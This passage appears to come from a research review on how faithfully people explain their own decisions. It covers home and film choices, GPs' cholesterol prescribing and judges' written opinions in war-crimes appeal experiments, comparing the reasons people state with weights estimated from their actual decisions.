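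V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that attribute. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75, the kitchen has a weight of 0.20, and nothing else counts. A big home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.2, is worth 0.715. A smaller home with a fine kitchen, scoring 0.4 and 0.9, is worth 0.48, so the participant should take the big one. The shortcuts are simpler versions of the same formula. Someone who decides by size alone, for example, has a weight of 1 for size and 0 for everything else. A computer finds the weights and shortcuts that best reproduce the participant's choices, and these are the estimated weights. Only 40% of participants used the full formula. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people look less self-aware than they were.

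Finally, the researchers calculated the correlation between each participant's stated and estimated weights. They ran the study twice with homes and once with real films. In the film version, participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stated and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
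| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for outside observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| People who were right about all three shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the home studies had based their decisions on a single attribute, which made a perfect score easy to get, but the others scored almost as well. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between a third and a half were right about all three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

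Morris and colleagues recruited observers to test whether participants were only applying plausible theories, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accurately describing how that person had decided. The participants described their own decisions clearly more accurately, even without such a bonus. They must have known something about their decisions that the choices alone did not reveal. This knowledge need not have come from looking inward, since someone may remember that she has always hated small homes. But participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against memory as the explanation. Newell and Shanks cite three older studies in which people also predicted their own responses better than observers could.

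These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. Only three people predicted a figure as high as 0.80. NIST's doubts about self-knowledge were therefore close to expert opinion, which was wrong about this task.

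Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why. Reasoning ability did not predict accuracy, and neither did people's own ratings of how insightful they were.

These findings are compatible with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues gave people a table of nine labelled attributes, all respectable reasons to rent a home, and asked about those nine. They shuffled the order of the homes and attributes, but did not ask whether the order had influenced anyone. A participant could report all nine weights perfectly and still be unaware of a tenth influence. Morris and colleagues think that people may be less aware of attributes that nobody has spelled out for them, and that people may not know or admit that a social bias affected them.

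### Confidence in an answer and in an explanation

People are poor judges of how they rank against others, but NIST notes that in one study of face perception, their estimates of their own performance varied with the difficulty of the task. Their confidence in a single answer is more informative. For example, an eyewitness's confidence predicts whether she is right if she states it soon after the event and the questioning has not contaminated her memory.

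People's confidence in their explanations deserves less trust than their confidence in their judgments. Most people who missed every swapped photograph were sure they would have noticed a swap, and people who thought themselves insightful were no better than others at describing how they chose a home. If a doctor says she is unsure of a diagnosis, a colleague should probably take a second look, but the colleague learns much less from hearing that she is sure why she made it.

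### What to expect of professionals

Nisbett and Wilson thought that some professionals would explain themselves fairly well. Earlier researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to different factors, and compared their answers with weights estimated from their actual judgments. They found serious discrepancies but also some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to training, because a profession teaches its members which factors should count, and they can recite these whether or not they have any insight into their own thinking. To test for this, they proposed asking a stockbroker how a colleague weighs the same factors. If his account of the colleague predicts his own decisions as well as his account of himself does, he is probably reciting what he was taught.

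Reciting textbook reasons may be good enough for a patient, since a doctor's explanation can be faithful whether she introspected or remembered a textbook. But if she departs from the textbook without realising it, she will give the textbook's reasons for a decision she made for other reasons.

The experiments suggest that professionals should be most accurate about a factor's influence on their judgment when they see the factor as a separate item, their profession recognises it, and they get regular feedback on it. A doctor looking at a cholesterol reading should know whether it affected her judgment. She should be better at saying which factors mattered than how she combined them.

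Professionals are likely to be worse at reporting influences that don't look like reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the order of cases, the contrast with the previous case, the setting, other people's posture and tone of voice, and things that failed to happen. A judge may not realise that a defendant seemed cold to her because he never looked at his victim. A fingerprint examiner may correctly list the ridges he compared but leave out a detective's remark that made him look harder for a match. Delay should make such explanations less accurate, because people forget the details of the case and cite what usually matters in such cases instead.

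Experts are also likely to overrate some factors, as the students overrated the description of the messy crib. If a patient's file contains ten factors that could reasonably affect a doctor's prescription, she may say that most of them did when only two or three did. Researchers can check this by collecting many of her prescriptions, estimating from them how much weight she gave each factor, and comparing those weights with the ones she stated.

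## General practitioners explaining their prescriptions

In 1993, psychologists at the University of Plymouth tested whether British general practitioners (GPs) knew how they decided when to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. They chose these drugs because doctors then disagreed about when to prescribe them. The doctor has to weigh a patient's risk of heart disease against the cost and side effects of treatment that may last for years. Earlier research on these prescriptions had relied on surveys, which assume that doctors know how they decide. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) instead used judgment analysis, which estimates how much weight each doctor gave each factor from her decisions.

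### 130 invented patients

Thirty-five GPs from in and around Plymouth took part. Patients appeared one at a time on a computer screen, each as a list of 13 cues, including cholesterol level, age, smoking, diabetes, arteriosclerosis (hardened arteries), family history of heart disease, and attitude to treatment. For each patient, the doctor clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely she would be to prescribe.

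A computer generated the cue values at random, and the researchers chose a set of patients in which no two cues had a correlation above 0.20. In real patients, risk factors often occur together. If a doctor prescribes for people who have both diabetes and high blood pressure, nobody can tell which of the two influenced her. Random values make it possible to separate the influence of each factor.

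The researchers then fitted an equation to each doctor's ratings:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃ + e

Here r is the rating of one patient, each x is that patient's value on one cue, each w is the estimated weight of that cue, and e is the part of the rating that the cues don't explain. Ratings and cues are measured in standard deviations from their averages, so the weights for age and cholesterol can be compared. Multiple linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared e's. If cholesterol has a weight of 0.38, raising it by one standard deviation raises the rating by 0.38 standard deviations. When the cues are nearly uncorrelated, the square of a cue's weight is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the cue accounts for, which is 14% for cholesterol in this example.

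Because the cue values are random, a cue's estimated weight works like a counterfactual test. It estimates how the rating would have changed, on average across 130 patients, if only that cue had been different.

After the last patient, the interviewer went through the list of cues with the doctor. For each one, the doctor said which end of the range would make her more likely to prescribe, then rated from 0 to 10 how much the cue had influenced her decisions. These ratings, the stated weights, referred to the patients she had just seen, not to her practice in general.

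### Stated and estimated weights

Thirty-four doctors gave stated weights, and 33 produced usable ratings of the patients. The table shows some of the results. An effect is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

| Cue | Said it made them more / less likely to prescribe (of 34) | Significant effect, more / less likely (of 33) | Median stated weight | Average estimated weight |
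|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 / 3 | 20 / 2 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Arteriosclerosis | 28 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 / 5 | 7 / 1 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Smoking | 11 / 19 | 3 / 11 | −3.5 | −0.09 |
| Occupation (lower social class) | 3 / 7 | 3 / 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

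On average, doctors said ten of the 13 cues had influenced them, but only about four had a significant effect. Doctors were right about cholesterol but much less accurate about family history. Of 34 doctors, 31 said family history made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a significant effect on only seven of 33. Diabetes had the same median stated weight as family history but influenced far more doctors, so the stated weights were a poor guide to which of the two mattered more.

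The doctors' errors were mostly claims to have used cues whose estimated weights were close to zero. When a doctor said she had ignored a cue, she was usually right. This suggests that a statement like "I took no account of his job" is more believable than one like "I took account of his father's heart attack".

Chance alone would produce part of this asymmetry, however. About two-thirds of all the estimated weights were not significant, so a doctor who picked cues at random and denied using them would be right about two-thirds of the time. A doctor who named ten of the 13 cues at random would, on average, include about three of the four that had an effect.

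Clare Harries, who conducted the interviews, analysed the same doctors in more detail in her doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995). She found that some cues were much more likely to be overrated than others, but no doctor was significantly more prone to overrating than the rest. The doctors also described themselves as more alike than they were. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), the ratings predicted from their stated weights scored 0.62, and those predicted from their estimated weights scored 0.46. Random error in the estimated weights probably exaggerates this difference. Still, the pattern is what Nisbett and Wilson would expect if professionals repeat what they were taught should matter. Family history, arteriosclerosis and high blood pressure are all textbook risk factors for heart disease.

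The average correlation between a doctor's stated and estimated weights was 0.66, compared with 0.80 or more for people choosing homes and 0.57 for people choosing films. But the doctors' correlation reflects both the size of the weights and their direction, meaning whether a cue made the doctor more or less likely to prescribe. When Harries compared only the sizes, the correlation fell to about 0.51.

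### How small an effect 130 patients can reveal

Evans and colleagues treated cues without a significant effect as cues that the doctor had not used. But a weight can fail to reach significance because it is small, not because it is zero. Harries's thesis contains the figures for a rough calculation of how small. On average, the 13 cues accounted for 42% of the variation in a doctor's ratings (R² = 0.42). With 130 patients and 13 nearly uncorrelated cues, the standard error of a weight is about

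√((1 − R²) / (130 − 13 − 1)) = √(0.58 / 116) ≈ 0.07

An estimated weight has to be about twice its standard error, or 0.14, to be significant. If a doctor's true weight for a cue is 0.14, the experiment has an even chance of detecting it. The true weight would have to be about 0.20 for the experiment to detect it four times out of five.

If a doctor's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point line and her weight for family history is 0.14, she rates a patient whose parent had heart disease about 9 points higher than a patient with no affected relatives. This experiment would miss a real influence of that size half the time.

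The averages over all the doctors are more informative than the counts. The average weight for family history was 0.06, but with 33 doctors its standard error is about 0.02, so the true average is very unlikely to be zero. If every doctor had a true weight of 0.06, about four would have reached significance by chance, not far from the seven who did. The results therefore don't show that the other 26 doctors ignored family history, and many of them probably used it a little.

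The doctors still greatly overstated the influence of family history. Its median stated weight was more than three-quarters of cholesterol's, while its average estimated weight was about a sixth of cholesterol's. Family history probably did play some part in their decisions, but a patient or colleague who heard their explanations would think it played a much larger one.

Harries also found that the stated weights accounted for 21% of the variation in a doctor's ratings, half as much as the estimated weights. This comparison somewhat favors the estimated weights, because the computer fitted them to the same ratings they had to predict. Thirteen weights fitted to 130 random numbers would account for about 10% of the variation. But Harries cites earlier studies in which the estimated weights did better on new cases too. She also cites a study of 89 physicians who assessed rheumatoid arthritis.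 For 49 of them, weighting every cue equally gave better predictions than their stated weights.

### Smokers

The doctors disagreed most about smoking. Nineteen said it made them less likely to prescribe, and 11 said it made them more likely. Smoking significantly lowered the ratings that 11 doctors gave and raised those that three gave.

When invited to comment, some doctors said that lowering a smoker's cholesterol wasted money and effort because the smoking was so much more dangerous. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient changed his behaviour. Evans and colleagues summarised another common view as "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" They suspected that moral attitudes played a part, since doctors less likely to prescribe for smokers also tended to be less likely to prescribe for overweight patients.

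These doctors knew the medical facts. In a later study for her thesis, Harries asked 36 other GPs, in Cornwall, how likely they would be to prescribe for each of 100 invented patients, and then asked them to judge each patient's risk of heart disease. On average, smoking had more weight than any other cue in their judgments of risk. Yet 17 of the 36 doctors were less likely to prescribe the more a patient smoked, when the patient was one they considered to be at higher risk.

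Regression can confirm that smoking made a doctor less likely to prescribe, but it cannot show why. Smoking would have a negative weight both for a doctor who thinks the drug would be wasted and for one who thinks the patient undeserving. The instructions give some reason to doubt the doctors who said they wanted to use the drug to make patients change. According to the instructions, the patient had already been advised to stop smoking, and his cholesterol level reflected any changes he had made or was likely to make. A doctor who said she withheld the drug to make him quit was either disregarding this or describing what she does with real patients.

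### Other explanations for the mismatch

A doctor who explained her prescribing from memory of real patients might describe her practice accurately but give weights that did not match her ratings of invented patients. The doctors spent an average of 17 seconds on each invented patient, while a consultation at the time lasted about seven minutes. The invented patients' cholesterol also ranged only from 6.5 to 8.0 mmol/l, so that treatment would be neither automatic nor out of the question. A wider range would have increased the weight of cholesterol in the ratings and reduced the other weights.

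The doctors may also have had no stable way of deciding, but this does not seem to explain their poor insight. When they rated the first 30 patients again about ten months later, the average correlation with their original ratings was only 0.35. Most of the same doctors also rated 130 patients for drugs to prevent migraine. Those ratings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.71 after ten months, but the doctors' stated weights were hardly more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69 with the estimated weights.

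A more serious objection is that the equation assumes a cue has the same effect whatever the other cues are. A doctor might consider a patient's attitude only if the medical case for the drug is strong. Attitude would then decide some cases and make no difference to the others, so its average weight would be small. If the doctor said attitude was very important, that would be true of the cases where it was considered. Harries tested whether linear modelling had produced the mismatch and concluded that it had not. She also found that doctors whose ratings fitted the equation badly tended to be inconsistent, whereas doctors following a more complicated rule should have been consistent. But some doctors do seem to use such rules. Six of the 36 in Cornwall described their prescribing in ways that a single weight per cue could not express.

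The doctors may have overrated cues because they took "bearing on your decision" to mean medical importance. Family history, for example, makes a case more serious whether or not it leads to this particular prescription. The Cornwall study tested this explanation by also examining judgments of risk, where medically important cues should also matter. The doctors overrated cues in those judgments too, and their stated weights were no more accurate for risk than for prescribing.

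Finally, doctors may know how they decide but be unable to express it as numbers from 0 to 10. To test this, Harries turned each doctor's weights into a bar chart. About ten months after the original task, 32 of the Plymouth doctors looked at sets of 12 charts, one of which was their own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. Three random picks would include the doctor's own chart 25% of the time. With the cholesterol charts, 17 of 30 doctors found their estimated weights and 18 of 30 found their stated weights. With the migraine charts, 12 of 30 found their estimated weights and 12 of 30 found their stated weights.

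The doctors clearly recognised something, but they were no better at recognising the weights they had stated than the weights estimated from their decisions. Those who picked out their estimated weights had not described them significantly more accurately in the interview. Harries concluded that the doctors did not have a fuller self-knowledge that the interview had failed to bring out. The test is weak because ten months is a long time, and a doctor can recognise her own chart from one unusual bar without knowing what the other 12 should look like.

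### Information looked at and information used

Harries suggests that doctors report what they paid attention to. In another experiment, 30 of the Plymouth doctors rated 100 of the original patients again, but the screen showed only the names of the cues. The doctor had to press a key to see a patient's cholesterol level or family history. The typical doctor looked at between six and seven cues per patient, more than the four or so that significantly affected the ratings.

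Harries then compared the stated weights from the original interviews with how often each doctor looked at each cue. She left out 11 doctors, mostly because the way they made decisions seemed to have changed since the first experiment. For the other 19, the average correlation was 0.65. The correlation between their stated weights and their estimated weights in the new experiment was only 0.46.

Harries and colleagues later published this experiment and the one with the bar charts in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). They describe what the doctors looked at as similar to the doctors' stated weights but "dissimilar to the pattern of information use". "Dissimilar" seems too strong, since the thesis gives an average correlation of 0.59 between how often a doctor looked at a cue and the size of its estimated weight. The gap between 0.65 and 0.46 may also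 overstate the role of attention. The number of looks is an exact count, while an estimated weight contains random error that lowers its correlation with anything else, so some gap would have appeared even if the doctors had known equally well what they looked at and what they used.

If the suggestion is right, a doctor who says "I considered the family history" is telling the truth, but the listener is wrong to assume that it affected the prescription. These doctors would do fairly well under American lending rules, which tie a loan officer's stated reasons to the factors he actually reviewed, but worse under NIST's accuracy principle. Another possibility is that a shared belief about what should matter determines both where doctors look and what they say. Harries found support for this too, and her experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

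### What doctors say as they decide

Doctors interviewed after a decision have time to construct reasons for it. Denig, Witteman and Schouten (2002), in *Scope and nature of prescribing decisions made by general practitioners*, avoided this by asking 61 GPs to think aloud as they chose treatments for five patients with urinary infections or stomach complaints. In 118 of the 305 transcripts, the doctor chose a treatment without any specific deliberation, which Denig and colleagues call habitual behaviour. Doctors acting this way chose both recommended first-choice drugs and second-choice ones.

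If someone later asked one of these doctors why she had prescribed that drug, "it is what I always prescribe" might be the most faithful answer. A list of the drug's advantages could justify the choice very well, but it would not describe anything she had thought about at the time. The advantages may have persuaded her years ago, when she formed the habit, so they might explain the habit even if they don't explain the individual decision.

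NIST suspected that judgment becomes more automatic, and so harder to describe, as expertise grows. Denig and colleagues found no relation between a doctor's experience and the type of decision process. But all the participants were practising GPs, who may have formed their habits early. Doctors can also think of a reason without saying it, so the absence of a reason from their account does not prove that they did not consider it.

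Thinking aloud may change how doctors decide, which is one reason Harries did not use it. In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values* (2004), 20 doctors in Stockholm thought aloud as they made decisions, and half of them also rated at intervals how willing they were to prescribe. The two halves' decisions did not differ, but no group decided in silence, so the study cannot show whether thinking aloud made a difference.

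In *Understanding General Practitioners' Antibiotic Prescribing Decisions in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* (2020), 21 GPs in Belgium watched video recordings of their own consultations and became aware that experience, intuition and untested assumptions, as well as objective criteria, had influenced their decisions. These accounts sound more candid than a list of risk factors, but they are still self-reports, and nobody used the GPs' prescriptions to calculate whether the assumptions had made a difference.

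### What doctors write

Written explanations are often very short. In *An Annotated Corpus of Textual Explanations for Clinical Decision Support*, Roller, Burchardt and colleagues (2022) collected several hundred explanations from eight physicians in Germany, four junior and four senior. The physicians had up to 30 minutes to read each kidney transplant patient's records. They estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, of a rejection, loss of the transplant or an infection within 90 days, and justified each estimate in writing.

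The average explanation had about 19 words and symbols, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 9 to 28. Most explanations described the patient's current condition, often with laboratory values such as creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Many noted that a symptom was absent. Others gave a summary such as "good general condition", which another physician would understand but could not easily check. One physician put a patient's risk at 90 and explained only that it resulted from the case history.

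The explanations also became more one-sided as the estimated risk rose. For estimates of 25 or less, physicians mentioned an average of 1.9 factors that lowered the risk and 1.0 that raised it. For estimates above 75, they mentioned 3.6 factors that raised the risk and only 0.1 that lowered it. The high-risk patients may have had few factors in their favour, but physicians who had settled on a high estimate may also have left out factors that counted against it, as someone justifying a conclusion would.

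For half of their patients, the physicians first saw a computer program's estimate and the features that had influenced it most. A physician could then cite creatinine in exactly the same words whether it had worried her or she had accepted the program's estimate and needed a reason for it.

The program also relied on features that physicians would be unlikely to mention, such as the number of laboratory values recorded in the past 60 days. Roller and colleagues point out that this feature may make sense, because many tests suggest that the treating doctor was worried. A physician might likewise raise her estimate because a patient's file is thick, without writing that down as a reason. Judgment analysis could in principle detect this, but each physician saw only 30 patients, whose records contained far more than 13 cues.

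## Judges' written opinions and what moved their decisions

Researchers usually give one case to many judges, change a feature of it for some of them, and compare the votes. They can rarely ask each judge to decide 130 invented cases, as the Plymouth psychologists did with GPs. This counterfactual test on a group can show that the feature changed some decisions, but not which ones. If the judges also write down their reasons, researchers can check whether anyone mentioned the feature.

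### One appeal, two generals

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They adapted the appeal from the case of Momčilo Perišić, once Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general. In their version, the general sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied army in the Bosnian war, knowing that its soldiers were killing civilians. A trial court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting the soldiers' crimes.

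The appeal depended on one question of law, whether a person aids and abets a crime only if his help is "specifically directed" at it. If the law did require this, the judges had to acquit, because even the prosecution agreed that the defendant had supported the army's war effort in general and not its crimes in particular.

Each judge read about one of two generals, who differed in ways that have no bearing on what aiding and abetting means. Ante Horvat, a Croat, had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, had mocked the tribunal and told it he was sorry only that "too few of Serbia's enemies" had died.

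Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the tribunal. In the Vasiljević case, the tribunal had included specific direction in its definition of aiding and abetting, which helped the general. In the Šainović case, it had rejected that requirement, which helped the prosecution. Both precedents were weak. The Vasiljević definition was a passing remark in a discussion of a different kind of liability, and the officer in Šainović had served in the same army as the killers, unlike Horvat or Vuković.

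Law professors who answered a survey expected the precedent to matter more than the general's character, even though they knew from the survey that the precedents were weak. The paper's *Online Appendix* lists each judge's vote on whether to uphold the conviction.

| | Precedent favours the general (Vasiljević) | Precedent favours the prosecution (Šainović) | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
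| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both generals | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction more than twice as often as Horvat's. According to Spamann and Klöhn, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions.

The appendix covers 32 judges, but later papers on the experiment count 31. They may have excluded a judge who voted to acquit Horvat but wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment.

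### What the judges wrote

Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and ten of them followed it. Others relied on the wording of the tribunal's statute or on policy. Some feared that a conviction would turn ordinary military aid into a crime, while others feared that an acquittal would let commanders use their official positions to avoid responsibility.

Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons did not mention the generals' characteristics. The *Online Appendix* has one small exception, a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and wrote that Horvat had failed to condemn the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". But this judge was dismissing Horvat's remorse, and no judge cited either general's attitude as a reason for their vote.

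The general's character may have affected the judges' decisions by changing how they read the law. All five judges who discussed the Šainović precedent in Vuković's case followed it, and one called its definition "persuasive and authoritative". Only three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case followed it, and one of the others wrote that there was enough disagreement to treat the question as open. Two judges acquitted Horvat on the ground that his help had not contributed substantially to the crimes, a point that neither side had disputed. No judge acquitted Vuković on that ground. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are what we would expect if judges found the law less clear when it pointed towards punishing a man they liked.

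### Leaving out a cause and giving a false reason

A judge who writes that the law does not require specific direction may sincerely believe it, and her vote may depend on that belief. Every sentence of her explanation may be true, but the explanation is incomplete because she leaves out why she found this reading of the law convincing when many judges who read about the other general did not.

For many of the judges, it may also be complete. If a general's bad character can only make a judge harsher, then of every 87 judges who would uphold Vuković's conviction, 41 would also have upheld Horvat's, and the difference in character decided the votes of the other 46. A lawyer cannot tell the two groups apart from their opinions, because both would give the same legal reasons.

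NIST's accuracy principle allows an explanation to be brief, so an omission does not automatically make it unfaithful. But this omission is more than a technical detail, because Vuković would have had good grounds to complain if he had known that his insults had changed the outcome.

It is harder to say whether any judge gave a false reason. One who upheld Horvat's conviction wrote that he had based his decision "largely on the precedent set", which is false if the precedent had no effect on him. But only 14 judges read one precedent and 18 read the other, so the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 34 percentage points. The Šainović precedent could have raised the share of convictions upheld by as much as 30 points without the experiment detecting it. Some of the ten judges who said they followed the precedent may well have done so.

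### How strong the evidence is

Three judges' votes contradict their reasons, probably because they pressed the wrong button. One wrote "I would affirm" after voting to reverse. With these votes corrected, 9 of 17 judges upheld Horvat's conviction and 14 of 15 upheld Vuković's, so the gap narrows from 45 percentage points to 40. Without the three judges who gave no legal reasons, it narrows further to 33 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

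The two versions of the case differed in more than the general's likeability. Vuković's allies had besieged Sarajevo and Horvat's had shelled Mostar, and American judges may have remembered more about Sarajevo from the news. The prosecution in Vuković's case, but not in Horvat's, urged the tribunal to make a "strong statement" that generals at headquarters can be as guilty as soldiers. That argument could have persuaded a judge who did not dislike Vuković. The experiment therefore shows that one or more of these differences affected the judges' decisions, but it is not possible to tell which from the reasons they gave.

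The judges worked with unfamiliar law and little time, and their votes had no consequences. One who upheld Horvat's conviction wrote that the outcome might have been completely different with the usual time for review. Under these conditions, judges may rely more on their feelings about a defendant than they do at work.

Experiments with other cases have had mixed results. Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* describes several in which Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie gave American judges short written cases. In one case, an immigrant had pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Their answers depended partly on whether he had come to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant or to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. But Katz cites another study in which political sympathies affected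 how laypeople and law students interpreted ambiguous rules, while judges and lawyers showed no such bias.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They had registered their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and only weak evidence that the law did. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, warn that the large unexplained part of judges' decisions could come from either legal or non-legal influences, so it should not be assumed to be bias.

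In Katz's own experiment, 339 legal practitioners decided cases and gave written reasons. In one of the four cases, they had to decide whether someone who left plastic containers of drinking water outdoors had littered. Some read that the water was for hikers, and others that it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy influenced the decisions in two of the four cases, even when the practitioners' written reasons did not mention the fact meant to arouse it. The practitioners were less biased when Katz told them to follow the plain meaning of the rule than when he told them to consider its drafters' intentions or the best policy.

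### Law students

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools who had decided the same appeal. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent and not with the general's character, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. The two groups also differed in how they consulted the documents and in the kinds of reasons they wrote.

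Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism and the judges' approach realism. Posner and Saran (2026), who gave the same appeal to a language model in *Judge AI*, point out that most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges. An experienced judge may have learned that a rule can produce a bad result, and may look for a way around it when it does. On this view, the judges' attention to character could reflect skill, although skill does not easily explain why they would change the definition of aiding and abetting because a defendant was rude.

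Experience did not bring the judges' decisions closer to the kind of reasons lawyers give. When a student cites the precedent, it is more likely to have influenced her decision than when a judge cites it in the same words. This fits NIST's suspicion that expertise makes judgments harder to explain, but does not confirm it, because judges may also be more practised at leaving out what an opinion should not contain.

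### Chinese judges and precedent

Chinese judges have the opposite reason to be selective about what they cite. The Supreme People's Court forbids them to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for officially selected "Guiding Cases", of which it had issued only 92 by the end of 2017. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) traces the ban partly to a fear that case law would give judges too much independence from the Communist Party.

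Many Chinese judges say that precedent matters little to them. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong Province, 52% said earlier cases barely influenced their decisions and another 10% said they had no influence. In a survey of 663 judges in Sichuan, almost half agreed that judges "need not and should not resort to prior cases". But judges who described their work to Western researchers in 2005 and 2006 said they did consult earlier cases for guidance.

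Liu and colleagues gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 judges who were attending academic writing courses in Hangzhou in 2016. They used the same two generals and the same two weak precedents, and added a strong precedent, Bešić, under which a judge who followed it had to acquit. They adapted Bešić from the tribunal's decision to acquit Perišić, the general on whom they had based the case, changing the names and some of the facts.

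| Convictions upheld | Weak precedent for the prosecution (Šainović) | Weak precedent for the general (Vasiljević) | Strong precedent for the general (Bešić) | All precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 9 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Both generals | 18 of 21 (86%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |

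The strong precedent more than halved the share of convictions upheld. If all three precedents had the same effect, differences this large would arise 2% of the time. The computer also recorded that the judges spent an average of 2.9 minutes reading the precedent and 0.8 minutes reading the statute, and that 68% of them opened the precedent first.

Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and six of those 14 refused to follow it. Of the six judges who acquitted after reading the strong precedent, only one cited it. The precedent's effect was just as large among the judges who did not mention it, so it was not due only to the few who cited it, who may have thought international law allowed them to.

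The main weakness is that only ten judges received the strong precedent. Two of the six who acquitted apparently did so because they thought an individual should not answer for the acts of a state, a reason unrelated to specific direction. When Liu and colleagues left out seven judges whose reasons seemed to ignore the law or the facts, the differences between the precedents shrank, and chance alone would produce differences that large about 10% of the time.

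A larger experiment also casts some doubt on the result. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, including China and the United States. This appeal also included a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant, but *Judges in the Lab* reports "No Precedent Effects" in its subtitle. The Chinese judges in the earlier experiment may have been unusually responsive to precedent, or the result may have been partly due to chance.

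If the result holds, the Chinese judges' reasons were unfaithful because they usually left out a precedent that influenced the votes, whereas American judges often cited one that had no detectable influence. In both countries, the written reasons match what the legal system allows judges to rely on better than what influenced their votes.

Liu and colleagues write that the Chinese judges "concealed" the influence of precedent. That is a fair description of the documents, but it doesn't show that the judges were dishonest. Some may have knowingly followed the precedent and left it out because of the ban. Others may have read it, found its argument convincing, and presented the argument as their own. The parties can still learn something true about why they won or lost from an opinion that repeats the argument without its source. But leaving out the source makes the next case harder to predict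 for a litigant who cannot afford a lawyer who knows earlier decisions well.

### Legal arguments for biased decisions

In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) studied how judges justify improperly influenced decisions. They first showed in experiments that irrelevant facts could sway Chinese judges. In one experiment, which Katz describes, a landlord was late in letting a tenant move in, and judges awarded the tenant more compensation if they had read that the landlord had poor moral character.

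Liu and Li then examined the judges' reasoning and found several techniques for making such decisions look lawful. The table illustrates each technique with reasons that American and Chinese judges gave in the war-crimes appeal, though those judges may not have been biased.

| Technique | Example from the war-crimes appeal |
|---|---|
| Interpreting a legal standard or concept to fit the result | A Chinese judge agreed that the law requires "specific direction", but defined it as knowingly giving material help, and upheld Vuković's conviction |
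| Adjusting whether a law applies | An American judge dismissed the definition in the Vasiljević precedent as a passing remark that did not bind the court, and upheld Vuković's conviction |
| Inferring or denying causation | An American judge found that Horvat's support had not contributed substantially to the crimes, and voted to acquit |
| Inferring or denying foreseeability | A Chinese judge wrote that a senior officer like Horvat should have been able to foresee the massacres, and upheld his conviction |
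| Drawing different conclusions from the same facts | One American judge took the secrecy of Horvat's scheme for paying officers as a sign of guilt, while another saw only general support for an army |

Honest judges use all of these techniques too. They have to decide what a concept means, whether a precedent applies and what a defendant could have foreseen, and reasonable judges often disagree on these questions. An appeals court reading a single opinion is therefore unlikely to be able to tell a rationalisation from a sincere argument. Liu and Li conclude that carefully elaborated reasons do not guarantee that a judge is being transparent.

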